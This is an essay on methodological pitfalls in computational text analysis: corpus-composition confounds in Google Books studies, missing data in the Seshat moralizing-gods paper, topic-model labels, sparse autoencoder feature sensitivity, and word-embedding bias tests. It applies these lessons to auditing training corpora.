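The usual defence against these criticisms is that the work is exploratory. Topic models suggest patterns, the scholar then investigates them by reading, and nobody claims that the model has proved a hypothesis. Martin Paul Eve, whose work Da treated gently, gives a good example in *digital ways of looking* (2019). He had retyped David Mitchell's novel *Cloud Atlas* to analyse it by computer, and Da thought the literary result small for the labour. He accepted that as a fair comment on the article she had read. But the computer had also drawn his attention to the novel's use of the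 present tense in only one section, which he had half-noticed but could not have stated with confidence. He then checked this by reading the text. The defence works for Eve because a false lead would only have wasted an afternoon, but it doesn't work for a developer who deletes documents because of a feature score.

### Bode: a collection is not the literary record

Da and her critics argued mainly about how to analyse texts. Katherine Bode, a literary scholar at the Australian National University, asked where the texts come from. She had set out her argument in *The Equivalence of "Close" and "Distant" Reading* (2017) and returned to it in the Critical Inquiry forum, where she complained that the field prizes modelling and plays down the work of building and documenting data.

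Bode argues that a digital collection differs from the literary record it stands for. Many decisions determine which works end up in it. Publishers printed some works, and libraries kept some of what they printed. Later, someone scanned part of what the libraries had kept, and software turned the scans into text, with errors. Each decision favours some writers over others, and Bode notes that large platforms such as Google Books and HathiTrust privilege dominant literary cultures. Even a complete set of titles would mislead if it held one copy of each under its date of first publication, because people also read reprints, imports and newspaper serials. A trend across such a collection may therefore reflect how the collection was made rather than what people wrote and read.

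Bode proposes treating a dataset like a scholarly edition, with a published account of how each part got there and what is missing. She did this for around 10,000 novels and novellas that she found in digitised nineteenth-century Australian newspapers. She found Aboriginal characters throughout these works, although many critics had believed that they left out Aboriginal people, in keeping with the legal fiction that the land had belonged to nobody.

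Underwood was less worried about how scholars build their collections. Bode quotes him as calling debates on the subject "well-intentioned red herrings" that distract from questions of method. His view is reasonable when several collections, built in different ways, show the same trend. But many studies use only one collection, and the three discussed below went wrong, or at least became much harder to believe, because of what was in their data.

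### Google Books and the growth of scientific prose

Google Books contains the text of millions of scanned books, and Google publishes how often each word or short phrase appears in them by year, as a share of that year's total. Psychologists treated these figures as a record of changing values. In 2012 Pelin Kesebir and Selin Kesebir reported that words such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" had become rarer in American books over the twentieth century, as had about three-quarters of fifty words for particular virtues, such as "honesty" and "patience". They concluded that moral character had lost importance in American culture.

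Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds examined what the shares were shares of. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (2015), they compared the vocabulary of different decades between 1800 and 2000 with a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a word makes up a share p of one decade's text and q of another's, and m is the average of p and q, the word contributes

½ p log₂(p/m) + ½ q log₂(q/m)

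to the difference between the decades. A word that is equally common in both contributes nothing. The total is a plain sum over words, so researchers can list the words that account for most of the change.

Many of those words came from academic writing. Scientific and professional texts made up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century, which added more of their vocabulary, including references to figures and the years in citations. A rise in mentions of recent years might therefore come largely from bibliographies rather than from growing public interest in the present. Pechenick and colleagues also pointed out that the collection resembles a library with one copy of each book, so a prolific author whom hardly anyone reads can outweigh a bestseller. They found that the second version of the fiction collection was the only English dataset largely free of the problem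 with professional texts.

A change in the mix of texts can look like a moral trend. Suppose novels and essays use "honesty" 20 times per million words, scientific texts use it twice, and neither rate ever changes. If science grows from 10% to 50% of the collection, the overall rate falls by 40%, from 18.2 to 11 per million, even though no writer has become less interested in honesty. Statisticians call this confounding. The mix changes over time, and the analyst mistakes its effect for an effect of time itself.

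Pechenick and colleagues didn't show that every trend in Google Books is an artefact, and the virtue words may have declined in novels too. But the overall curve doesn't show whether they did. To find out, a researcher would have to compare novels only with other novels, and sermons only with other sermons.

### The surge in distorted thinking

Johan Bollen and colleagues knew about these criticisms when they published *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (2021). Cognitive distortions are habits of thought that therapists associate with depression, such as expecting catastrophe or labelling oneself harshly. The researchers chose 241 short phrases to mark twelve kinds of distortion. The phrase "I am a", for example, was meant to pick up self-labelling. They tracked the phrases across 125 years in more than 14 million English, Spanish and German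 books from Google Books. The phrases became much more frequent after the 1980s, and passed their levels during the Great Depression and both world wars. Bollen and colleagues suggested that whole societies had shifted towards the language of depression and anxiety. They considered whether changes in Google's sample could explain the pattern, and did not think so.

Schmidt, the historian who had checked Da's statistics, disagreed in a reply written with Steven Piantadosi and Kyle Mahowald, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (2021). They traced the surge to the growing share of fiction in Google's book collection in recent decades. Novels are full of dialogue and people talking about themselves, so phrases such as "I am a" become more common when the share of novels rises, regardless of the public's state of mind. The example of "honesty" showed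 a similar effect, with a growing share of science making a moral word less common.

Bollen and colleagues replied that the surge was robust, and the two sides never agreed. Regardless, the original inference is doubtful because it relied on two weak assumptions. The first was that the phrases indicated distorted thinking, but a character who says "I am a doctor" is not distorting anything. The second was that a rise across the whole collection reflected a rise among comparable books. Having fourteen million books makes random error tiny, but it does not make the phrases better indicators of distorted thinking or correct for changes in the mix of books.

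### Moralizing gods and the missing records

In the Critical Inquiry forum, Bode said literary studies could learn from other humanities fields, where researchers build rich datasets together and share them. One of her examples was *Complex Societies Precede Moralizing Gods Throughout World History*, a paper by Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues that had appeared in *Nature* a few weeks earlier and was later retracted.

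Some researchers think that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers to cooperate, and so helped large societies to form. If so, such gods should appear before societies become large. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this with Seshat, a database in which researchers record what historians and archaeologists know about past societies. They covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, with 51 measures of social complexity and four of supernatural punishment for moral offences. Contrary to the theory, they found that most of the growth in complexity came before the first recorded moralizing god in a region. The gods tended to appear only once a society had passed about a million people.

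Bret Beheim and colleagues examined how the analysis handled missing data. The dataset had 801 observations of whether a region had moralizing gods in a given century, with 299 marked present, 12 absent and 490 unknown. The analysis counted every unknown as an absence, so about 98% of the absences it used were missing data.

These blanks were not random, because historians usually learn what a people thought about divine punishment from written texts, and writing tends to appear in large, complex societies. For a society without writing, there is often no evidence of whether people believed their gods punished wrongdoing. If every blank is coded as "no", that belief will seem to begin when writing does, after the society has grown, even if people had held it for a thousand years. When Beheim and colleagues reran the analysis without coding the blanks as "no", the finding did not hold, and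 under some plausible assumptions it reversed.

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in July 2021, which removed its evidence but left the question open. They have since published new analyses and still maintain that complexity generally came first, which may be true. The case also supports Bode's wider point about sharing, since Beheim and colleagues could find the mistake only because they had the data and the code.

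### The dilemma applied to features

Da's dilemma suggests a rule of thumb for someone auditing a corpus through a model's features. The auditor doesn't need features for a finding that simple word counts already establish, and needs evidence besides the features for any other finding. For example, word counts can show that a set of novels is much concerned with marriage, but showing that the novels look down on the poor takes more evidence than word counts and a feature with a promising label.

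The rule is sound within limits, but the dilemma behind it is incomplete, because a result can be robust, obvious, both or neither. Da claims that almost nothing is robust without also being obvious, which is an empirical claim that examples can refute. In 2013, after a newspaper received a tip, two experts in computational stylistics compared a crime novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith with the work of several candidates. Their results pointed to J. K. Rowling, who then admitted that she had written it. Bode's finding about Aboriginal characters is another example. An example from feature studies is the maths sentence in Tulu-3's training data, which a text search could have counted once somebody knew to look for it.

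Results also seem more obvious once people know them. In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed a large study of American soldiers by listing what appeared to be its findings, for instance that educated men had more psychological trouble in the army than uneducated men. He imagined readers finding each one too obvious to be worth the expense, then told them that the study had found the opposite in every case. Da rejects the defence that results only seem obvious in hindsight, and argues that good criticism deepens what people half know, while these studies reduce it to truisms. That may be so, but an editor still can't settle whether a result was obvious by asking people who have already seen it. Researchers can instead ask experts to predict the result beforehand.

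The dilemma also omits a worse case for an auditor, a result that is surprising, robust and wrong. The rise in "I am a" would remain after the removal of any thousand books, because the mix of books shifts across the whole collection. A features study can go wrong in the same way. A developer might compare two years of web text and find that a feature for contempt fires on 4% of documents in the earlier year and 6% in the later. The web may have become more contemptuous, or the later crawl may include more forums. Ten more sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds would probably show the same 2-point rise in either case.

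The remedy is to compare rates within each source. Suppose contempt appears on 10% of forum pages and 2% of news pages in both years. If forums grow from a quarter of the corpus to half, and news makes up the rest, the overall rate rises from 4% to 6% even though neither source has changed. A developer can make this comparison because it knows where each document came from.

Missing records are harder to notice in an audit than in a historical database, because a sparse autoencoder has no way to record "unknown". If the contempt feature misses a contemptuous passage, perhaps because the model processes its language poorly, that passage gets the same zero as a kind one, and both lower the corpus's average contempt score. The error will probably be largest for dialects and small languages, where the model had the least text to learn from. Auditors could then wrongly conclude that those communities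 write with unusual kindness.

An auditor can check the zeros by reading a random sample of the documents on which the feature did not activate. If 300 such documents contain no contempt, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the documents without activation do. In a corpus of ten billion documents, nearly 100 million of them could still contain contempt.

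## Topic models: whether a label describes what was found

Scholars who use topic models have to name the topics themselves, and a wrong name can invalidate a finding even when the calculations are correct. They have worked on this problem for twenty years, and several of their tests also apply to a language model's features.

### What the software returns

The standard topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) by Blei, Ng and Jordan, is based on a simplified account of how people write. The writer first draws a mixture of topics, say 70% war and 30% family, from a Dirichlet distribution, which sets how likely each possible mixture is. For every word, the writer then picks a topic at random in those proportions, then a word at random according to that topic's word probabilities.

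Nobody writes by picking a topic for each word and then drawing the word from that topic, but software can assume they do and work backwards to find topics that would explain the documents. One common method assigns every word in the collection to a random topic, then repeatedly goes through the words and reassigns each one. A word is more likely to go to a topic that already has many of the document's other words and in which that word is common. Suppose eight of the other ten words in a document belong to topic A and two to topic B, while "honour" makes up 1% of topic A and 3% of topic B. The odds of assigning "honour" to A rather than B are roughly 8 × 0.01 to 2 × 0.03, or 4 to 3.

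This procedure produces topics without names such as "war" or "family". Each topic gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands of words, and scholars usually look at the ten or twenty most probable. In *Alien Reading*, Binder (2016) gives examples from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. One list, beginning "passions passion pleasure person love pride", is easy to name, but Binder warns that some topics are inscrutable and that many follow conventions of writing more than subjects. He cites a topic that Lisa Marie Rhody found in a collection of poems, whose top words were "death", "life", "heart" and "dead". The obvious label, "death", would have misdescribed some of these poems. Rhody linked the topic to the language of elegy and used it to show elegiac qualities in works by African American poets that were not explicitly about death.

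### Finding the word that doesn't belong

Researchers used to compare topic models mainly by how well a model trained on some documents predicted the words in others. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether people could make sense of the topics. In their word-intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and a sixth word, the intruder, in random order. The intruder is improbable in this topic but common in another, so people can't pick it out just because it is rare. Among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick apple. Someone who sees no common theme has to guess, and will be right about one time in six.

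One topic that a model found in *New York Times* articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" as its top words. Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although the model had included it in the topic.

The topic-intrusion test checks whether topics fit documents. A person sees a document's title and first few sentences, and four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the topics with the most weight in the document, and the person has to find the fourth, the intruder that the researchers added. The score compares the model's weight for the intruder with its weight for the topic the person picked. If these are 1% and 30%, the score is ln(0.01/0.30), or about −3.4. A correct answer scores 0. People mostly agreed with the model about Wikipedia's article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not about the article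 "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

Chang and colleagues ran both tests on three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, trained on 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. One kind allows for topics that tend to occur together. It usually predicted new documents best but scored worst on the tests with people. The test itself may be part of the reason, since an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot. Still, models that predicted better did not produce more interpretable topics, and often produced less interpretable ones. Sparse autoencoders could have the same problem, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, regardless of whether a person could name those features.

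Chang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that topics are good enough for exploring a collection. But their word test covers only a topic's top five words, so a topic can pass even if its lower-ranked words are about something quite different.

### Ships' logs as texts

A topic made up of thousands of words is hard to view all at once. Ben Schmidt, the historian who later checked Da's statistics, got around this by using places instead of words. In *Words Alone* (2013), he ran LDA on American ships' logs from the nineteenth century, treating each voyage as a text and each day's position, rounded to a tenth of a degree, as a word. This gave him about 11,000 texts and 600,000 words, and he could plot every topic on a map.

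With nine topics, most of the maps looked reasonable at first, but one topic combined the shipping route between the eastern United States and England with the Pacific whaling grounds. Seven of its ten most frequent positions were on the Atlantic route and none were in the whaling grounds, so Schmidt would have labelled it "transatlantic shipping" if he had followed the usual practice of labelling a topic from its top ten. Another topic extended from New York to Rio de Janeiro, though its top ten positions suggested it was about the Gulf of Mexico.

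This was a hard test for LDA, because the model was given positions instead of words and had only nine topics for so many routes. A model with 25 topics separated several whaling grounds well. Schmidt therefore also tested real text, fitting a model with 125 topics to the 3,500 longest articles from *PMLA*, a journal of literary studies. He then split the words in each topic into two equal groups by date. One topic's top words included "grant", "state", "twain", "language" and "teachers", which suggests education in nineteenth-century America. Before 1959 the topic was mostly about universities and degrees, and afterwards it was mostly about Mark Twain. The abbreviations "BS" and "BA" fell from third and fourth place to 115th and 570th.

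Schmidt chose that topic because it was one of the worst, and he used the software's default settings. Another topic looked like "Jewish fiction", and a less careful scholar could have drawn a political conclusion from it. Before 1994 it mixed James Joyce's *Ulysses* with Russian novelists, and after that it had much more about the Arab world. Schmidt points out that it would be tempting to look for the moment when the journal's sympathies moved from Israelis to Palestinians. A chart of the topic's share by year would not have shown that its contents had changed, because it would have had one label and one line throughout.

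### Scores that stand in for readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers of topic models replaced them with formulas. The most popular, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), gives a topic a high score if its top words often occur near each other in a large reference collection. For a pair of words v and w, it is

NPMI(v, w) = log[p(v, w) / (p(v)p(w))] / −log p(v, w)

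where p(v, w) is the chance that both words appear in the same short stretch of text. If each word appears in 1% of stretches and both appear in 0.5%, the score is log 50 / log 200, or about 0.74. If they occur together only as often as chance predicts, it is 0. The topic's coherence score combines the scores for all pairs of its top words.

Such scores had agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of older topic models. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, surveyed 40 papers that introduced newer models based on neural networks and claimed more coherent topics. They found that none of the papers had tested this claim systematically with people. They then compared LDA with two neural models, recruiting at least fifteen people per topic. One of the neural models had clearly the best NPMI scores. People found intruders more accurately in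 that model's topics, but rated LDA's topics higher.

The automatic scores correlated with human judgements, but never by more than 0.48. In simulated comparisons, even the best of them indicated a significant difference about a fifth of the time when people saw no meaningful one. The formulas gave higher scores to obscure topics, whose words seldom appear except together. People knew the words in the highest-scoring neural model's topics about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models.

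The tests with people had faults too. A topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker" among its top words makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper printed property listings, but only 23% of people found the intruder word. Hoyle and colleagues argue that evaluation should start from what a particular user needs, because collections and analysts differ. Their follow-up, *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), compared topics with categories that people had assigned to the documents, and found that neural models matched those categories less well than LDA did and were less stable.

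### More than one answer

LDA can also find different topics in the same collection from one run to the next. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of articles that praise soldiers, praise bankers, mock soldiers and mock bankers. In each article, half the words express the attitude and half concern the occupation. A model with two topics can separate soldiers from bankers, or praise from mockery, and both solutions fit the word counts equally well. The result may depend on the random assignments at the start, so someone auditing the collection for values could learn about attitudes from one run and occupations from another.

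A topic model fitted to a real collection of documents has many possible solutions, each better than any small change to it but not necessarily the best overall. *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2016) showed that some topics reappear across these solutions while others do not, and that a substantive conclusion can depend on which solution the software reaches. The paper recommends comparing solutions before relying on one, and using a starting point computed from the data instead of drawn at random. Such a starting point makes the result repeatable, but a repeatable topic can still have the wrong label.

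The political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart defended the use of topic models in *Text as Data* (2013), on the condition that researchers validate every application, because a method that works on one collection of documents may fail on another. They accept that all quantitative models of language are wrong but argue that some are useful. When the software discovers the categories, they want evidence that the results are as valid as those from a method that starts with known categories. A researcher might read documents from each topic, compare them with hand-coded ones, and check whether use of the topic changes with events. For example, if a topic labelled "terrorism" in senators' speeches did not grow after September 2001, the label would probably be wrong.

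This standard is sensible, and features can meet it too. But it requires evidence for a label to come from the corpus being audited, regardless of how the label scored elsewhere.

### Labels from the strongest texts

Researchers usually label a feature from the texts on which it fires most strongly, much as scholars name a topic from its top words. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that fires on 2,000 documents. The 20 documents on which it fires most strongly all express contempt for the poor, so a language model labels the feature "contempt for the poor". The auditor then reads samples of the other documents and estimates how many fit the label.

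| Strength of the feature | Documents | Share that fit the label | Documents that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 10 to 20 | 180 | 70% | 126 |
| 5 to 10 | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| Under 5 | 1,200 | 10% | 120 |
| All | 2,000 | 22% | 446 |

The feature fires on 2,000 documents, of which 446 are contemptuous. The rest are charity appeals, budget reports and novels with poor characters. The label fits all of the top 20 documents but is wrong for 78% of the 2,000. A developer who deleted all 2,000 would lose 1,554 harmless ones. Deleting only those with activations above 10 would remove 200 documents, of which 146 fit the label, but would leave 300 of the contemptuous ones in the corpus.

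An auditor could adapt Schmidt's check by date, sorting the feature's documents by source instead and labeling each group separately. The forum posts might get the label "mockery of the poor" and the news reports "poverty statistics". If so, a rise in the feature's overall rate would not show which kind of text had become more common.

### How automatic labels earn their scores

The standard procedure includes a test of the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, trace it to work in 2023 on individual neurons, the single units of a network. A language model uses the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the label gets a high score if the predictions are good. *DECODE* (2026), which studies failures in this process, explains that researchers introduced such scores because the labelling models are prone to unfaithful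 explanations.

A label that is too broad or too narrow can lose points on this test, provided that the new passages include weak activations. But the test is poor at detecting a feature that misses much of what its label describes. Suppose one passage in 1,000 expresses contempt for the poor, and a feature fires on exactly half of those passages and on nothing else. The test uses ten passages that activate the feature and ten random ones that don't. The chance that a random passage is one of the feature's misses is about 1 in 2,000, so only about one test in 200 will include any. In the other 199, the label can get a perfect score while the feature misses half the contempt. (Features of networks with random weights can also earn good label scores.)

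### How much a feature misses

Tian and colleagues measured these misses directly. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages and had a language model write ten similar ones. They ran the new passages through the model that the SAE was built for. If the feature fired on seven of the ten, its sensitivity was 0.7.

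The researchers left the feature's label out of the instructions because, in early trials, adding an automatic label made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They thought this was because labels were sometimes too general or imprecise. Their results may therefore be better than a test based on the labels would produce, and an auditor who searches for what a label describes depends on that label being accurate.

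In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, most of the features tested did well. But of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Human raters, who weren't told which passages were which, confirmed that bad imitations were not the main cause. They judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

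So about 6% of the well-labelled features had a serious problem of this kind. An auditor who is exploring could tolerate that rate, but it covers only features that had passed two checks. Each feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 passages from two million tokens, and at least 90% of those passages had to activate it even when the researchers kept only ten tokens on either side. These checks excluded 79% of the features in SAEs of this size, and would probably exclude a feature for an attitude that takes a paragraph to become clear. In 112 smaller SAEs, the average sensitivity was 0.83 before the check on shortened passages and 0.98 after it, though the shortening itself may partly explain the lower figure.

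Larger dictionaries did worse, with average sensitivity falling from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues compared, and the trend in the Gemma SAEs remained when they adjusted for how often features fired. Their largest dictionary was far smaller than the 34-million-feature dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

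One known cause of missed texts is feature absorption, in which a general feature does not fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra if the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra, since the training penalty discourages using both. A larger dictionary has room for more of these specific features, which may explain part of the trend. Absorption could also affect an audit of values. If a small dictionary has one feature for contempt and a larger one adds features for contempt towards beggars, immigrants and the old, the general feature may stop firing on those kinds of contempt. An auditor who tracks only the general feature would then find less contempt in the same corpus with the larger dictionary.

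## Word embeddings: whether geometry measures prejudice in the source texts

Scholars using a topic model have to work out what each topic is about, but with word embeddings they usually start from the concept. For example, they list words for women and unpleasant words, then measure how close the vectors for the two lists are. They then have to show that this closeness measures an attitude in the texts. Researchers have argued for a decade about whether it does, and their arguments are relevant to features because a language model's activations are also vectors.

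### The association test

In the Implicit Association Test, psychologists time people as they pair words with categories. People respond faster when they have to pair flowers with pleasant words than when they have to pair insects with them. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built a version for embeddings, the Word Embedding Association Test, which replaces reaction times with cosines. It uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

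s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

and the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose X contains "engineer" and "carpenter", Y contains "librarian" and "nurse", A contains only "he", and B contains only "she". The cosines in this example are invented.

| Word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
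|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| carpenter | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| librarian | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| nurse | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.30 |

The means are 0.2 and −0.2, and the standard deviation is about 0.224, so the effect size d is about 1.79, out of a maximum of 2. If every s were a tenth as large, d would still be about 1.79. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets separate cleanly, even if the gap in cosines is tiny.

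To test significance, the researchers pool the target words, split them into two equal sets in other ways, and count how often a split gives a larger difference than the real one. With two words in each set, only six splits are possible, so even a perfect separation would turn up by chance one time in six, while eight words in each set allow 12,870 splits.

Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and reproduced every psychological finding they tried. The effect size was 1.50 for associating flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, 1.41 for associating European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones, and 1.81 for associating male names with career and female names with family. They took the word lists from the psychologists, which left them little room to pick words that would produce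 the effect. They also warn that the "subjects" of the test are words, not people, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable with those from human studies. For the same reason, a tiny p-value doesn't show that another sample of web text would give the same result.

A related test compared the gender association of 50 occupation words with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women, and found a correlation of 0.90. This is good evidence that embeddings pick up facts about the world, but a score that tracks employment this closely does not necessarily reflect prejudice.

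### A century of census data

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) made the most thorough external check in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They averaged the vectors of words for women, did the same for men, and measured how much closer each occupation lay to one average than to the other. In embeddings trained on Google News, this score accounted for 46% of the variation in women's share of each occupation in 2015, measured on a logarithmic scale (a correlation of about 0.68). Occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero.

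Garg and colleagues then used embeddings trained separately on American texts from each decade from 1910 to 1990. The scores correlated significantly with women's share of occupations in the census in every decade, and a given score corresponded to about the same share throughout. For instance, an occupation scoring −0.05 had about 12% women. The average score also moved towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share rose, but this is weaker evidence because any two steady trends over five decades will correlate. For ethnic groups, which they identified by surnames, the correlation with the census was strong for Hispanic workers and only just significant for Asian workers.

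To test whether the scores reflected more than women's share of each occupation, they used online workers' ratings of how strongly each occupation was stereotyped as male or female. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in embedding scores, and women's share for 41%. With both in one regression, the ratings still predicted the scores, but women's share no longer did so significantly. Ratings and shares are presumably strongly correlated, so the regression can't separate their effects perfectly, but the result suggests that embeddings record stereotypes as well as employment.

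However, the raters only had to know the stereotypes, not believe them. A newspaper column complaining that everyone assumes surgeons are men may push "surgeon" towards "he" as a sexist joke would. The census and the ratings are therefore evidence that certain associations were common in the texts, but they don't show whether the writers endorsed them.

The study also reports findings that cannot be checked against its outside data. In the embedding for 1910, the adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "hateful" and "monstrous", and by 1990 they included "passive" and "sensitive". This change fits what historians know, but nobody collected ratings in 1910 to compare it with. Garg and colleagues did find that their scores for 230 adjectives agreed with people's ratings of how male or female the adjectives seemed in 1977 and 1990, which supports the gender results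 for those decades. They also acknowledge that surviving texts may not reflect popular attitudes. An auditor needs other evidence for any claim that the outside data do not cover.

### Analogies that could not come out fair

The best-known evidence of sexism in embeddings came from analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program looks for the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, king) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, woman)

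and finds "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, takes its title from another result of this formula.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard analogy software never returns a word from the question, so it can't answer "doctor" when asked "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" They removed this rule and reran some of the famous analogies.

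| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

Without the rule against repeating a word from the question, the program tends to repeat one, so its answers don't show that the embeddings are fair. On a standard set of analogies, its accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.21 without the rule, mostly because of answers like "man is to king as woman is to king". "Man" and "woman" occur in similar contexts, so replacing one with the other barely changes the result. A stereotype may still be the reason "nurse" ranks second. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases, and object only to using analogies to find them.

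Bolukbasi and colleagues also used their own formula for generating analogies, which depends on a distance threshold and on how many words the program can choose from. Nissim and colleagues found that the female counterpart to a male doctor could be "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" or "gynecologist", depending on those two settings.

Researchers' choices of which answers to report were also a problem. In a paper on racial and religious bias, Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported the answer "warzone", which ranked about 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it. In an earlier version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally asked their questions the wrong way round and still found an answer that seemed to confirm the bias. They reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but the embedding had produced "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police",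 and they later corrected the mistake. A test for prejudice has to be able to return the unprejudiced answer, and researchers should report how far down the ranking they found their examples.

### Which documents happened to be there

In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) asked how much embeddings depend on the particular documents in a collection. They used four algorithms and six collections of the size that social scientists often study, such as 9,729 opinions from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. For each combination of algorithm and collection, they trained 50 models on the same documents in the same order, 50 with the order shuffled, and 50 on bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample draws as many documents as the collection contains, replacing each one before the next draw, so some appear several times and about 37%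 don't appear at all.

Shuffling the order made little difference, but bootstrapping increased the variation for all four algorithms. The words closest to "pregnancy" in the court opinions included "viability" and "abortion" in one run, "incarceration" and "visit" in another, and "stepfather" and "throat" in a third. Antoniak and Mimno print seven of these top-ten lists, and no word appears in all of them. A scholar with only one model could have concluded that judges associate pregnancy with abortion or with prison, depending on the run.

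They recommend averaging over bootstrap samples, and about 20 are enough. The average is more stable than a single result, and the spread shows which differences are too small to trust. Neither accounts for documents missing from the collection. The problem was worse in smaller collections, so it should matter less for common words in a corpus of trillions of tokens. But even in a corpus that large, the name of a small town or a small religious group may depend on a few documents.

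### Which words stand for women

Every test of this kind also depends on the list of words chosen to represent a group or an attitude. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 such lists from 18 highly cited papers, seven of which reused lists from earlier work. Some lists already contained part of the association they were used to measure. A list for domestic work included "mom", which ties the concept to women before anyone has looked at the texts. A list for unpleasantness included "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which may be more common in texts about some groups regardless of what the writers think of those groups.

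As a test, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained 20 models on bootstrap samples of reviews of romances, and 20 on reviews of history and biography. They measured how close six published lists of female words lay to the unpleasant words. One list included "nun" and "heroine", and another "nanny" and "socialite". The six lists gave similar results for romance but widely different results for history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. In *[Re] Badder Seeds*, van der Togt, Tiyavorabun and colleagues (2022) rewrote the study's code from scratch and reproduced most of its results, including the disagreement among the female lists.

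Some word lists can't work. Two surname lists, one for black Americans and one for white Americans, both included names such as Harris and Robinson, and the method could hardly tell the lists apart. Methods that match words in pairs, such as "man" with "woman", can also mislead. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairings in a set of social class words, such as "richest" with "poorest", the mismatched pairs produced a stronger common direction than the original pairs.

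Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues had already found that the association test needs paired words of similar frequency, and that people can choose words to get the result they want. They also proved that the test systematically overestimates bias, as *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes. Researchers still use it to compare corpora. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) applied it to 82 Wikipedia corpora and 75 web corpora in different languages, with word lists translated from English. A difference between countries could arise because a translated word is rarer in one language or has a second meaning. A finding about a corpus should hold for several reasonable word lists that researchers chose before they saw the results.

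### Change where there was none

To study how meanings change, researchers train embeddings on text from successive decades and measure the distance between a word's old and new vectors. Some had used these distances to propose laws, such as that frequent words and words typical of their category change less, and that words with many meanings change more. Dubossarsky (2018) notes in *Semantic change at large* that nobody had tested whether the distance measured change accurately.

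In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) looked for the same laws in text where no meaning could have changed. Their real corpus had ten million five-word phrases from English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999. For one control corpus, they shuffled the phrases so that every "decade" contained the same mixture of years. For another, they drew 30 samples of ten million phrases from 1999 alone and compared a word's vectors across the samples.

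Words still appeared to change, and rare words appeared to change most. In the samples from 1999, the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.915 for vectors of raw counts. It weakened to −0.295 when the researchers adjusted the counts for how often each pair of words would occur together by chance. It strengthened again to −0.793 when they compressed the adjusted vectors, a common next step that distorted rare words more than frequent ones. They concluded that the law about frequency was largely an artefact of the method, and that the law about words with many meanings was largely an effect of frequency. The law about typical words still held, but much more weakly.

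This matters for studies of prejudice because the names of small minorities are often rare words. A study might wrongly conclude that attitudes towards a small group had shifted more than attitudes towards a large one, when writers had only mentioned the small group less often. Repeating the analysis on a control corpus in which no such shift can exist would expose the mistake.

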